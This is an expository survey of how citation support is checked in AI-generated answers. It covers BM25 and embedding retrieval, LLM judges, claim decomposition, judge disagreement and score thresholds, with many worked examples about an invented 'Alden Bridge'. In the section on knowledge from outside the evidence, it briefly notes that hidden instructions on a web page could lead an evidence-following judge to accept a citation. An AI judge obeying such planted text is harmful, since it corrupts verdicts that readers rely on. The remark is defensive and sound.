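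Repeated sampling does not require access to probabilities. The program runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that accept the citation as the score. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one and allow only eleven different scores. A panel uses the same method but runs the prompt on different models instead of repeating it on one.

Designers can also assign numbers to labels. Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Such conversions can overstate how well a judge's labels agree with an expert's. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test on Chinese legal reports, measured agreement between a model and an expert with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.82 for the labels to 0.87 for the numbers, partly because some neighbouring labels had the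 same number.

### Checking one fact at a time

Hu and colleagues also tested a step-by-step verdict:

1. The model splits the claim into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each fact, the model labels the evidence as supportive, contradictory or irrelevant.
3. A fixed rule combines the labels. The verdict is contradictory if the evidence contradicts any fact, supportive if it supports every fact, and irrelevant if it is irrelevant to every fact. If it supports some facts and contradicts none, the verdict is partially supportive.

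The claim about the bridge and the ferry contains two facts. The near copy supports the opening date and is irrelevant to the ferry, so the rule returns "partially supportive". The contradiction conflicts with the date, so the rule returns "contradictory" regardless of the label for the ferry. The model itself never has to output "partially supportive", the label it gets wrong most often.

With examples in the prompt, the method raised GPT-4o's overall score from 66.4% to 71.6%, the largest gain among five models. GPT-4o's F1 on partially supportive evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

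Without examples, four of the five models scored slightly lower overall with this method than with an ordinary verdict prompt, and all five did worse on claims that rest on a single citation. Hu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the splitting step. Splitting a claim that contains only one fact has no benefit, and a bad split can lose part of the claim's meaning. The prompt told the model to return such claims unchanged, but this did not prevent the errors. The method also needs one model call for the split and another for each fact, even when the designer has already split the answer into short claims.

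Hu and colleagues report gains of up to 16 points on claims that require several citations together. The largest gain without examples in the prompt was for Qwen2.5-72B on chains of facts. Most of the scores in that category are multiples of 1/48, which suggests it had only about 48 cases, so a 16-point gain would correspond to about eight claims.

### Disagreement between judges

Leung and colleagues tested their eight judges on a report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, after planting errors in about 60% of its claims. Pairs of judges agreed on 76.9% to 93.6% of verdicts, counting relevance and support together. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 49.2% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 28.4% of the time.

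The judges caught most of the planted errors, including about 86% of the subtlest ones and nearly all negations, the type of error that BM25 handles worst. They differed more on citations that did support their claims, of which GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. These rates come from a single document designed to be difficult, in which only 18.4% of citations had support, so they may not carry over to ordinary answers.

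Verifiers also disagree widely on text from AI agents, which search, read and write in several steps. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on the same answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and much of the difference came from verifiers wrongly rejecting supported citations. The strictest verifier, an entailment model, recognised only 25% of supported claims in a separate human-labelled set.

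On 300 of the agents' cited sentences, three of the verifiers largely agreed about which citations were supported but not about which were unsupported. Their agreement on unsupported citations was between 0.27 and 0.30. Two verifiers that each flag 20 citations would score 0.30 if they had 6 of them in common. An editor who reviewed only the flagged citations would therefore see a mostly different list with each verifier.

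Model-written text may be harder to judge consistently. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had two models label the purpose of citations in scientific writing, such as support or contrast. Kappa was 0.52 for citations by people and 0.45 for citations by language models. This is only indirect evidence, because labeling a citation's purpose is different from checking whether the source supports the claim.

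Leung and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce noise. Goo and colleagues object that a majority vote has no link to the truth, and recommend testing the judge against human labels instead. Their objection is strong when the judges tend toward the same verdict. Thakur and colleagues re-examined 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and a human judge had disagreed, and both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B called about half of them partial support. A vote between those two models would keep that tendency. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar problem with conflicting evidence, as when an answer cites both the near copy and the contradiction. Single judges and voting panels both too seldom chose a verdict that left the conflict open.

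A panel of models is still useful against errors peculiar to one model. *L-MARS* (2025) compared how a Gemini model and Claude Haiku classified 57 legal claims using three labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, and most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as supported and partial. Clearer label definitions might remove some of these disagreements.

Human labels are needed to find out whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, because judges differ. Leung and colleagues' judges mostly erred by rejecting good citations, but in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 85% of the disagreements between the model and researchers were over claims that only the model called fully supported. The labelled examples should come from the kind of text the judge will check, and anyone who publishes a failure rate should name the judge.

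### Self-preference

Research on self-preference mostly concerns judges that grade whole answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured this bias by comparing a judge's marks for its own answers with the marks of other models, and found that writing style and the judge's post-training data both affect it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming a text's author can bias a judge in either direction.

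If one model writes an answer and then checks its citations, it might accept its own claims too easily. Neither paper measured this for citation support. A designer can still guard against it with little effort by removing the name of the model that wrote the answer, choosing a judge from a different model family, and showing the judge the claim without the rest of the answer.

### Length and order

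In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges compared answers to research questions. Answer length had little effect, as correcting for it left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged. The judges favoured answers with more varied citations, although they could not open the cited pages. A judge that checks whether evidence supports an answer therefore needs the text of that evidence, since it may otherwise reward how the citations look.

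Long evidence is harder to check when a program truncates it. Goo and colleagues found that using only the opening of each passage raised the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead checked the whole passage in overlapping windows, so that support could count wherever it appeared. Long claims can also cause errors. Thakur and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked information at the end of an answer sentence and rated the sentence fully supported, which is a reason to check long sentences in parts.

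When a prompt contains several candidates, their order can affect the model's choice. *Beyond the Surface* reduced this effect by swapping the positions of the two answers. When the model is selecting sentences, a designer could run the prompt several times, shuffling the sentences each time, and keep those that the model picks in most runs. Showing one passage at a time avoids the problem but requires more model calls.

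### Knowledge from outside the evidence

Facts a language model learned in training may influence its verdict. If it learned that a real bridge opened in 1932, it may wrongly accept a sentence about the bridge's repainting as support for that date. If it learned 1934 instead, it may wrongly reject a sentence that plainly gives 1932 as the opening year.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed evidence in rounds and repeated the check each time. Llama 3.1 8B tended to keep its verdict after the supporting evidence was gone. *Task Matters* (2025) examined cases where GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about whether an answer matched a reference, and found that GPT-4o also tended to rely on its prior knowledge. It warns that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 may still have this problem.

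Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this error because a judge that relies on memory will usually give the right label if most claims in the test are true and their citations are good. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses more than 7,000 claims for which the evidence conflicts with what the model has learned, because someone altered the facts or they changed over time.

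As a precaution, designers usually instruct the model to rely only on the cited text, as Thakur and colleagues do in their prompt. They can also repeat the check with the evidence removed. If the verdict is still "supported", it did not come from the evidence. *Task Matters* notes that pushing a model to follow the evidence more closely carries a risk of its own, because a web page can contain hidden instructions. A judge that obeys everything on the page might follow an instruction to accept the citation.

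### Inconsistent repeats

The same judge can give different verdicts on identical input, partly because of temperature, the setting that controls randomness when a model chooses its next token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed between runs. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and how providers batch requests.

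Larger models also give inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time for 40 pairs. For the other ten, two runs gave different verdicts about 32% of the time, which averages to 6.4% across all 50 pairs. The overall winner was the same in every run.

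*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that temperature made little difference, but it measured average scores over 650 questions, where individual changes largely cancel out. Some inconsistency is therefore tolerable when a company tracks its overall rate of bad citations, but not when a reader checks a single one. The same paper found that judges were more consistent when they reasoned at greater length or first wrote their own grading criteria.

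These experiments compared answers, so the rates may differ for citation support, but the remedy is still to set the temperature to 0 and take a majority vote over several runs. With two possible labels, a 32% chance that two runs disagree means the judge gives its more common label about 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, a majority of five gives that label about 94% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more repeatable, even when the more common label is wrong.

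## The question as context, and splitting an answer into claims

If the question is "When did the Alden Bridge open?" and the answer is "It opened in 1932," an attributor that receives only the answer cannot identify the bridge. A designer can supply the missing context by joining the question and answer into one search query, rewriting the claim so that it stands alone, or including the question in a language model's prompt.

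### Joining, rewriting and prompting

Bohnet and colleagues used the joined query for retrieval, but they also describe the idea behind rewriting. They consider the question "when did the first dinosaurs live" and the answer "230 million years ago" together to be close to the single statement that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago. With BM25, joining and rewriting can rank different sentences first. The scores below use the same four sentences and settings as before.

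| Sentence | "It opened in 1932" | Question and answer joined | "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932" |
|---|---|---|---|
| near copy | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| paraphrase | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| contradiction | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| repainting sentence | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With the joined query, BM25 ranks the contradiction first. The question adds the words "did" and "open", which occur only in "The Alden Bridge did not open in 1932 as planned", so BM25 gives them a high weight. If the program matches "open" with "opened", the contradiction still ranks first, scoring 1.72 to the near copy's 1.34. The near copy ranks first only if the program also drops "did" from the query, which lowers the contradiction's score to 1.22.

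The unchanged claim seems to do best only because the document is about a single bridge. It is the only query that ranks the paraphrase above the contradiction. But if the document also contained "The Corran Bridge opened in 1932", the unchanged claim would rank that sentence above the near copy, because the Corran sentence has the same matching words and is shorter. The rewritten claim would keep the near copy ahead because both contain the word "Alden".

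An embedding retriever makes one vector from the whole query. In the joined query, most words are about when the bridge opened and only one gives the year, so the vector should be close to that of any text about the opening, including "The Alden Bridge opened in 1934", which answers the question but contradicts the claim. GTR's training on questions and their answers probably makes this worse. Rewriting the claim adds the bridge's name without adding a question.

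A language model's prompt can label the question and the claim separately and include an instruction to use the question only to interpret the claim. Under that instruction, the correct verdict on the 1934 sentence is "not supported". A retriever's query has no such labels, so the question's words count the same as the claim's.

One comparison suggests that joining the question to the answer doesn't help when answers are long. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two simple baselines, DRQA and DRA. Judging by their names, DRQA searches with the question and answer, and DRA with the answer alone. On three question sets, with answers from GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 70B, DRA had the higher F1 in all nine comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.030. Long answers usually name their subject, so the question probably added little.

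### Stand-alone claims need more evidence

Long answers still contain pronouns after the first sentence. Yan and colleagues give the example of an answer about Mount Rainier, in which one sentence begins "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes". That sentence is a poor web search query on its own, so they have a language model replace such pronouns with names while it splits the answer into sentences.

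Rewriting can also raise the standard that the evidence must meet. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets a reader highlight part of a generated text, then rewrites the highlighted fact to stand alone and prompts a language model to find the source text for it. An entailment model checked the evidence against both the original wording and the rewritten fact. In summaries of several news articles, the evidence supported 62.5% of facts in their original wording and 49.7% after rewriting. In long answers to questions, the figures were 65.1% and 65.4%.

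The gap was wider when the text came from a system that chooses short source passages before it writes. When Hirsch and colleagues searched only those passages, support in the summaries fell from 71.5% to 42.4%. The passages often left out the wider topic. In one case, the evidence covered the issues raised at a confirmation hearing but did not mention the Supreme Court.

A claim's score can fall after rewriting even when the rewrite is good. An entailment model may accept evidence for "It opened in 1932" whatever "it" refers to. Once the claim is rewritten as "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932", the sentence "Cars first crossed the span in 1932" is enough only if another sentence identifies the span. A designer who rewrites claims should therefore let the attributor cite both sentences, or the attributor may reject good evidence.

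### Adding the question to a judge's input

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, tested whether the question helps a judge. They combined seven datasets of human-labelled claims and gave GPT-3.5 each claim and its evidence, either alone or with the question, the full response, or both. Neither addition improved the average score, and the extra text sometimes lowered it, so they left both out of their main experiments.

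Li and colleagues read the errors and found that the question could lead the model to judge whether the evidence was a useful answer. The model rejected evidence that supported the claim but did not quite address the question. Suppose the answer about the bridge also includes the claim that it is repainted every ten years, and cites a sentence that fully supports this. A model given the question "When did the Alden Bridge open?" may reject the citation because it gives no opening date.

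The question also can't supply context that is missing from the evidence. Of 321 errors that Li and colleagues examined, 15.6% involved missing information or an ambiguous reference. One claim said that Kellie Pickler won a season of a dance show, but the evidence gave only the surname. The human label was "not attributable", but GPT-3.5 accepted the citation. A judge needs more of the source document to resolve a name like that.

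*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives its judge the question, the whole response and every retrieved passage. The judge, GPT-4o, first classifies each statement as coming from the retrieved passages, the question, an earlier part of the response or the answering model's own knowledge. It then rates citations only for statements that come from the passages. For example, "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law" repeats the question, so it needs no citation. Removing the classification step substantially lowered agreement with human ratings.

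That result is weak evidence about the question itself, because the experiment removed a whole step. Human annotators traced only 0.6% of statements to the question, compared with 9.3% to earlier parts of the response, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the question. The test by Li and colleagues is more direct, but it used one older model and did not separate claims with unclear pronouns from claims that already stood alone. A cautious design would use the question to rewrite the claim, then leave the question out of the judging prompt.

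### The experiment by Ramu and colleagues

Ramu and colleagues combined question context with decomposition, which means splitting an answer sentence into smaller claims and checking each one. Their programs received a question, an answer and the answer's source document, and had to find the document sentences that support each answer sentence. They used two datasets.

| | Verifiability | QASPER |
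|---|---|---|
| Questions | 136 | 599 |
| Answers | written by search engines such as Bing Chat | written by specialists in language processing |
| Documents | web pages | research papers |
| Average sentences per document | 130 | 517 |
| Average words per answer | 73 | 15 |
| Supporting sentences per answer | 2.13 | 3.65 |
| Evidence marked for | each answer sentence | the answer as a whole |

In Verifiability, annotators judged the search engines' citations and marked the supporting sentences when a citation gave full support. In QASPER, the question writers saw only a paper's title and abstract, and other specialists answered the questions from the full text. Ramu and colleagues excluded answer sentences copied exactly from the document, since those are too easy to trace.

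They tested BM25, GTR, MonoT5 and four language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and the 70-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each attributor received the answer in three forms.

The simplest form of claim was the whole answer sentence. Atomic facts came from FActScore, an earlier method that splits each sentence separately, without taking into account the question or which statements need evidence.

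GPT-4 produced the coarse claims from a new prompt that contained the question and the entire answer. The instructions were to split sentences at conjunctions, resolve references using the question, and leave out repetition, introductions and anything irrelevant to the question. For example, if the question is about the Alden Bridge, "It opened in 1932" should become "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932".

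The prompt also included examples of good and bad claims. Language models often handle instructions containing "not" poorly, so Ramu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a list of good claims and a list of bad ones, and the program discarded the bad list. In one example, the question is where the music video for a song was filmed. A good claim is that the video was filmed at Oheka Castle, and a bad one is only that the song is "For You".

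The name "coarse" is slightly misleading, because that example splits one sentence into five good claims. One of them, that Long Island is off the coast of the eastern United States, is about as small as an atomic fact. On average, the prompt produced fewer claims per sentence than FActScore, but the two methods also differ in which claims they keep and how they word them.

A simple grammatical rule saved some work by skipping sentences that contain only nouns, pronouns, articles and at most one verb, such as "Alex is an engineer". It skipped 25 of 158 answer sentences in QASPER's development data and 22 of 184 in Verifiability's.

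### Merging the evidence

After splitting, a retriever has a separate ranking for each claim, and the program must merge them into one list for the answer sentence:

1. Take the first claim and add its highest-scoring document sentence to the list, along with the score.
2. For each later claim, add the highest-scoring sentence that is not already in the list.
3. When every claim has added a sentence, sort the list by score.

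Suppose the answer sentence is "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry", and the document doesn't mention a ferry. For the claim about the opening, the method selects the near copy, with a score of 0.9. The near copy is also the best match for the ferry claim, at 0.4, but it has already been selected, so the method adds the repainting sentence, at 0.3. The near copy is correctly first in the sorted list, but anyone who accepts the top two sentences also gets the repainting sentence, which doesn't support the ferry claim.

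The algorithm requires every claim to add something, so it relies on low scores to push such sentences down the list. It also compares scores from different queries, which is risky with BM25 because the maximum score depends on the words in the claim.

### The effect of splitting

The table gives F1 for each form of input. The scores cover only the top sentence from each retriever but everything the language models returned, so they can be compared within a row but not between the two kinds of system.

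| Attributor | Verifiability: whole sentence | Atomic facts | Coarse claims | QASPER: whole sentence | Atomic facts | Coarse claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GTR | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| MonoT5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
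| Llama 2 70B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

On Verifiability, coarse claims did best and atomic facts worst with every attributor. With coarse claims, the retrievers scored only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than with whole sentences. Their precision rose by two or three points while their recall barely changed, which fits Ramu and colleagues' explanation that the coarse prompt returns no claims for many sentences that need no citation. The retrievers therefore probably gained more from having fewer irrelevant queries than from better matching.

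The bad examples mattered most for GPT-4. Without them, its F1 with coarse claims fell from 0.42 to 0.39, the same score as with whole sentences.

On QASPER, splitting answers into coarse claims slightly lowered the retrievers' scores, BM25's most of all, but raised GPT-4's score from 0.16 to 0.26. Splitting them into atomic facts also helped all four language models on QASPER, although Ramu and colleagues write that this method performs poorly in every setting. GPT-4's recall rose from 0.15 with whole sentences to 0.27 with atomic facts, while its precision barely changed.

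Part of the QASPER gain may come from the selection prompt's two-sentence limit. If each claim gets its own two sentences, splitting an answer lets the model return more evidence. One answer in the paper lists the tasks that researchers used for an evaluation. Given whole answer sentences, GPT-4 returned three document sentences, none of them among the seven that annotators had marked. Given coarse claims, it returned seven, six of which were correct. Splitting helped GPT-4 search for each task, but a limit of two document sentences per answer sentence would have ruled out a complete list anyway.

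### Sentences that need no citation

Ramu and colleagues also counted unnecessary citations. In Verifiability, 573 answer sentences needed none.

| Method of splitting | Sentences wrongly given a citation | Share of the 573 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 509 | 89% |
| Coarse claims, without the question | 491 | 86% |
| Coarse claims, with the question | 473 | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in whether GPT-4 had the question when it split the answer, so comparing them isolates the question's effect. Including the question prevented 18 unnecessary citations, a small improvement, and the best method still made 473.

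For the search "paint cast iron", one answer began by asking whether the user wanted information and then recommended a wikiHow article. FActScore turned these sentences into "facts" such as "The person is looking for information." Coarse splitting without the question dropped the opening but kept the claim about the article, while coarse splitting with the question dropped both.

Dropping a claim because it does not answer the question can also hide an error. For instance, the claim that the wikiHow article contains a guide to painting cast iron might be false, but no attributor will check it once it has been dropped. Someone who wants to audit every factual statement should use the question to interpret claims but not to decide which ones to skip.

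Ramu and colleagues suggest that language models find better evidence partly because they consider the question. Their experiment can't show this, because the prompt for selecting evidence included the question with all three forms of input. Ramu and colleagues never compared the same model with and without the question.

### Why finer splitting did worse

Ramu and colleagues say that very fine splitting dilutes the information in a sentence. On Verifiability, recall and precision both fell with more claims, although the researchers would have expected recall to rise and only precision to fall. GPT-4's recall dropped from 0.76 to 0.69 and its precision from 0.26 to 0.18.

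Claims such as "This is a question", which FActScore produced from another sentence in the wikiHow answer, suggest how this happens. No useful evidence exists for this claim, but the retriever still ranks some sentence highest, and the merging algorithm adds that sentence to the list. If the sentence's score is high enough, it displaces evidence for a claim that matters. This may be why BM25 lost so much more than GTR with atomic facts, since BM25's scores are harder to compare across claims. However, Ramu and colleagues did not test the merging step separately.

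The experiment also doesn't show that small claims are bad in themselves. The two methods differ in claim size, access to the question and full answer, instructions about what to omit, and examples. A fair test of claim size would give FActScore's method the same context and have it skip the same sentences.

Other systems do well with small claims. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) reports better results than earlier systems after splitting answers into clauses and then atomic facts. Yan and colleagues also use atomic facts, but first replace pronouns with names. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, their F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.53 when searching with the whole answer. Their system also runs a new web search for each fact and edits the answer when the evidence conflicts with it, so splitting is not the only difference. Still, the results suggest that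 a small claim can be a good query if it makes sense on its own.

### Training a model to split and attribute together

Ramu and colleagues split the answer and then ran the attributor on the pieces. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one model to split the answer and find the evidence in a single response. Its training method is called DecompTune.

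In one example, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the answer is "Yes, both were American". The answer names neither man and depends on two documents. The model uses the question to write one claim about each man and then cites a sentence for each claim.

Sometimes even the question lacks the necessary name. A user might ask who wrote the 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway and get the answer "F. Scott Fitzgerald". The source names the author of *The Great Gatsby* in one sentence and its narrator in another. The prompt therefore has the model add the novel's title to the claims, so the model has to read the document while it splits the answer.

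Before training anything, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared two step-by-step reasoning prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, one with an instruction to split the answer into claims and one without.

| Dataset | F1 without splitting | F1 with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.696 | 0.802 |
| HotpotQA | 0.608 | 0.751 |
| QASPER | 0.491 | 0.478 |
| Verifiability | 0.272 | 0.402 |

The gains on MuSiQue and HotpotQA are unsurprising because they contain questions that require facts from several passages. On QASPER, splitting slightly lowered the score, whereas it had helped GPT-4 in the earlier experiment. The newer prompt asked for all supporting sentences rather than at most two, which strengthens the suspicion that the limit had lowered GPT-4's score on whole sentences. The models and scoring also differ, so the limit is only a partial explanation.

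DecompTune trains the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in two stages. The model first learns to imitate about 90,000 examples in which another language model has split an answer into claims and matched each claim to known evidence. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight responses to the same input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

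The rewards depend on whether the response has the right format, whether its citations occur word for word in the document, and whether they match the known evidence. The reward for matching is

correct citations ÷ ((1 − α) × citations returned + α × citations in the known evidence)

With α at 0.5, this is the ordinary F1. Balasubramanian and colleagues set α to 0.75, which favours recall. Suppose the known evidence has four sentences. One response has two citations, both correct, and another has eight, four of them correct. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but with α at 0.75 the first scores 0.57 and the second 0.80. In practice, the program also gives partial credit for text that nearly matches.

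The trained 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 0.642 on the four datasets, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.407 for the same Qwen model before training. Nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since the average after the imitation stage was 0.404.

These results show that a small model can learn the task, but they don't show how much splitting contributed to the gain, because Balasubramanian and colleagues did not use the same rewards to train a comparison model that cites evidence directly. The trained model also had an advantage over GPT-4.1 mini because its training data included examples from all four datasets in this comparison.

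They also tested both models on summaries of government reports and scientific papers, which were not in the training data, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The two models scored similarly on whether the citations together supported the text. The trained model scored 0.716 on government reports and 0.583 on papers, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.698 and 0.597. The trained model was clearly worse on whether each citation supported any part of the text. It scored 0.699 and 0.563, compared with 0.812 and 0.733 for GPT-4.1 mini, so more of its citations were unnecessary or wrong.

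## Thresholds and cut-offs: from a score to a decision

One answer in the Verifiability data, about how to paint cast iron, includes the claim "You can find cast iron paint on Amazon." No sentence in the source document supports it. When Ramu and colleagues tested the claim, MonoT5 returned a sentence advertising a guide to painting cast iron at home, while GPT-4 returned an empty list.

MonoT5 could not return an empty result, because a ranking always has a top item. A score threshold would let the program reject the whole list, but Ramu and colleagues call finding a suitable one "challenging and dataset-specific".

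Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* that word matching has a natural cut-off. BM25 gives a score of zero to a text that shares no words with the query, whereas embedding-based retrieval can compute a cosine similarity for any two texts. The cut-off helps less within a single document, where most sentences share at least "the" or "in" with the claim.

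### Rules for accepting evidence

Besides a fixed threshold and a top-k cut-off, a designer can use a stopping rule, which accepts sentences one at a time until a condition is met, such as a large drop in score. The table shows how all three work on the bridge sentences, using the earlier scores of 0.9 for the near copy, 0.8 for the contradiction, 0.5 for the paraphrase and 0.3 for the repainting sentence.

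| Rule | All four sentences | Only the contradiction and the repainting sentence | Only the repainting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 | near copy, contradiction | contradiction | none |
| Top 2 | near copy, contradiction | both | repainting sentence |
| Stop at a drop of more than 0.25 | near copy, contradiction | contradiction | repainting sentence |

Only the threshold can return nothing.

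A model can also learn where to cut a list. Rossi and colleagues tested one called Choppy on the top ten passages for each MS MARCO query. It discarded 90% of the passages and left no query without a result, so it must have kept one passage every time, which is in effect a top-1 cut-off. Most of these queries have only one relevant passage.

### Why the scores have no common scale

A BM25 score depends on the collection as well as on the two sentences. In the four-sentence document, the near copy scored 1.26. Suppose the same sentence appears in a document of 130 sentences with the same average sentence length, where "the" occurs in 100 of them, "in" in 60, "Alden" and "Bridge" in 40 each, "1932" in three and "opened" in one. The near copy would then score 5.28. A threshold of 3 would reject it in the short document and accept it in the long one.

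The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embedding models, even though its maximum is always 1. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ordered the pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

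Each model's scores fall in a narrow band, and training affects where that band lies. For example, the model E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01, and 82.6% of its cosines were 0.8 or higher. Ni and colleagues used the same temperature to train GTR. Tacheny did not test GTR, but its cosines may well cluster similarly.

Even with a single model, the right threshold can vary between queries, because contrastive training only compares passages for the same query. Rossi and colleagues retrieved 1,000 passages for each of 6,980 queries and applied one cosine threshold, set to preserve 95% of recall. This threshold kept all 1,000 passages for many queries and none for some others. One query had a single relevant passage in the top ten, but the threshold kept 366 of the 1,000.

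Their remedy is a small network that uses each query's vector to compute its own conversion from cosine to relevance. At the same recall, a single threshold on the converted scores removed 85% of all passages, up from 65%. For the query about pay, it kept only seven irrelevant passages.

MonoT5's score is at best a probability of relevance, and it also depends on how the claim is worded. Ramu and colleagues list MonoT5's scores for two correct evidence sentences before and after splitting the answer. One score rose from −0.043 to −0.021 and the other from −0.032 to −0.013. If these are logarithms of probabilities, as their size suggests, the probabilities rose from 0.958 to 0.979 and from 0.969 to 0.987. A threshold of 0.97 would have rejected both sentences before the split and accepted both afterwards.

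### When a good ranking gives bad decisions

A scorer can rank claims perfectly on two datasets and still need a different threshold for each. In this invented example, it scores six claims about an encyclopedia and six about a technical manual.

| Dataset | Scores of supported claims | Scores of unsupported claims | A threshold that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.60 |
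| Manual | 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.85 |

The AUROC is 1.0 on both datasets. A designer who tunes the threshold on the encyclopedia would choose about 0.60, which makes no errors there. On the manual, the same threshold accepts all six claims, half of them wrongly. A threshold of 0.85 works for the manual but rejects every claim about the encyclopedia. Pooling the two datasets would reveal the problem, because the AUROC over all 12 claims is only 0.83.

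*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a score that measures whether a question is answerable. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions in every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. Choosing a threshold for each dataset improved the results by 2.7% to 23.7%.

How much this matters depends on the scorer. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested programs that check claims against documents on ten datasets, first with a threshold tuned for each dataset and then with one fixed at the midpoint of the score range. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected.

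| Checker | Tuned for each dataset | Fixed at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| AlignScore | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1% | 74.7% |

SummaC-CV lost 21 points on one dataset, which left it barely better than guessing. MiniCheck-FT5 hardly needed tuning. Its training data included pairs of documents that differ by one missing sentence, so that only one of them supports a given claim. Most of the checkers also give scores near 0 or 1, so a small change in threshold affects few claims.

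### The cost of each error and the share of bad citations

Suppose accepting an unsupported citation costs A and rejecting a supported one costs R. If p is the probability that the citation has support, the expected cost is (1 − p) × A for accepting it and p × R for rejecting it. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ A ÷ (A + R)

If accepting an unsupported citation does as much harm as rejecting a supported one, the threshold is 0.5. On a medical site where it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 0.8.

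This rule requires an accurate p, and a score calibrated on one mix of citations is inaccurate on another. Suppose half of the citations in the calibration data had support, but a share π of the new ones do. If supported and unsupported citations each score much as they did before, the best threshold t on the old score satisfies

t ÷ (1 − t) = (A ÷ R) × (1 − π) ÷ π

| Share of citations with support | Accepting a bad one costs a quarter as much | Equal costs | Accepting a bad one costs four times as much |
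|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Real collections differ this much in how often the evidence supports the claim. In Leung and colleagues' deliberately difficult document, 18.4% of the citations were supported, compared with 89% of the claims that Xu and colleagues took from AI Overviews. If both kinds of error matter equally, the right threshold is about 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Tuning for balanced accuracy amounts to assuming the conditions in the middle cell of the table, which fit neither collection.

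### A stopping rule for combining evidence

*Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* compares top-k cut-offs with a stopping rule. Its system, ADiOSAA, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT splits an answer sentence into separate facts.
2. For each fact, an entailment model scores the document's sentences, and the program selects the one most likely to entail the fact.
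3. The program tries adding each remaining sentence to its selection. It keeps the best addition if the entailment probability rises by more than 0.3, and then tries again.
4. When no addition gains enough, the program stops. It then merges the lists for all the facts, removes duplicates and sorts the result by score.

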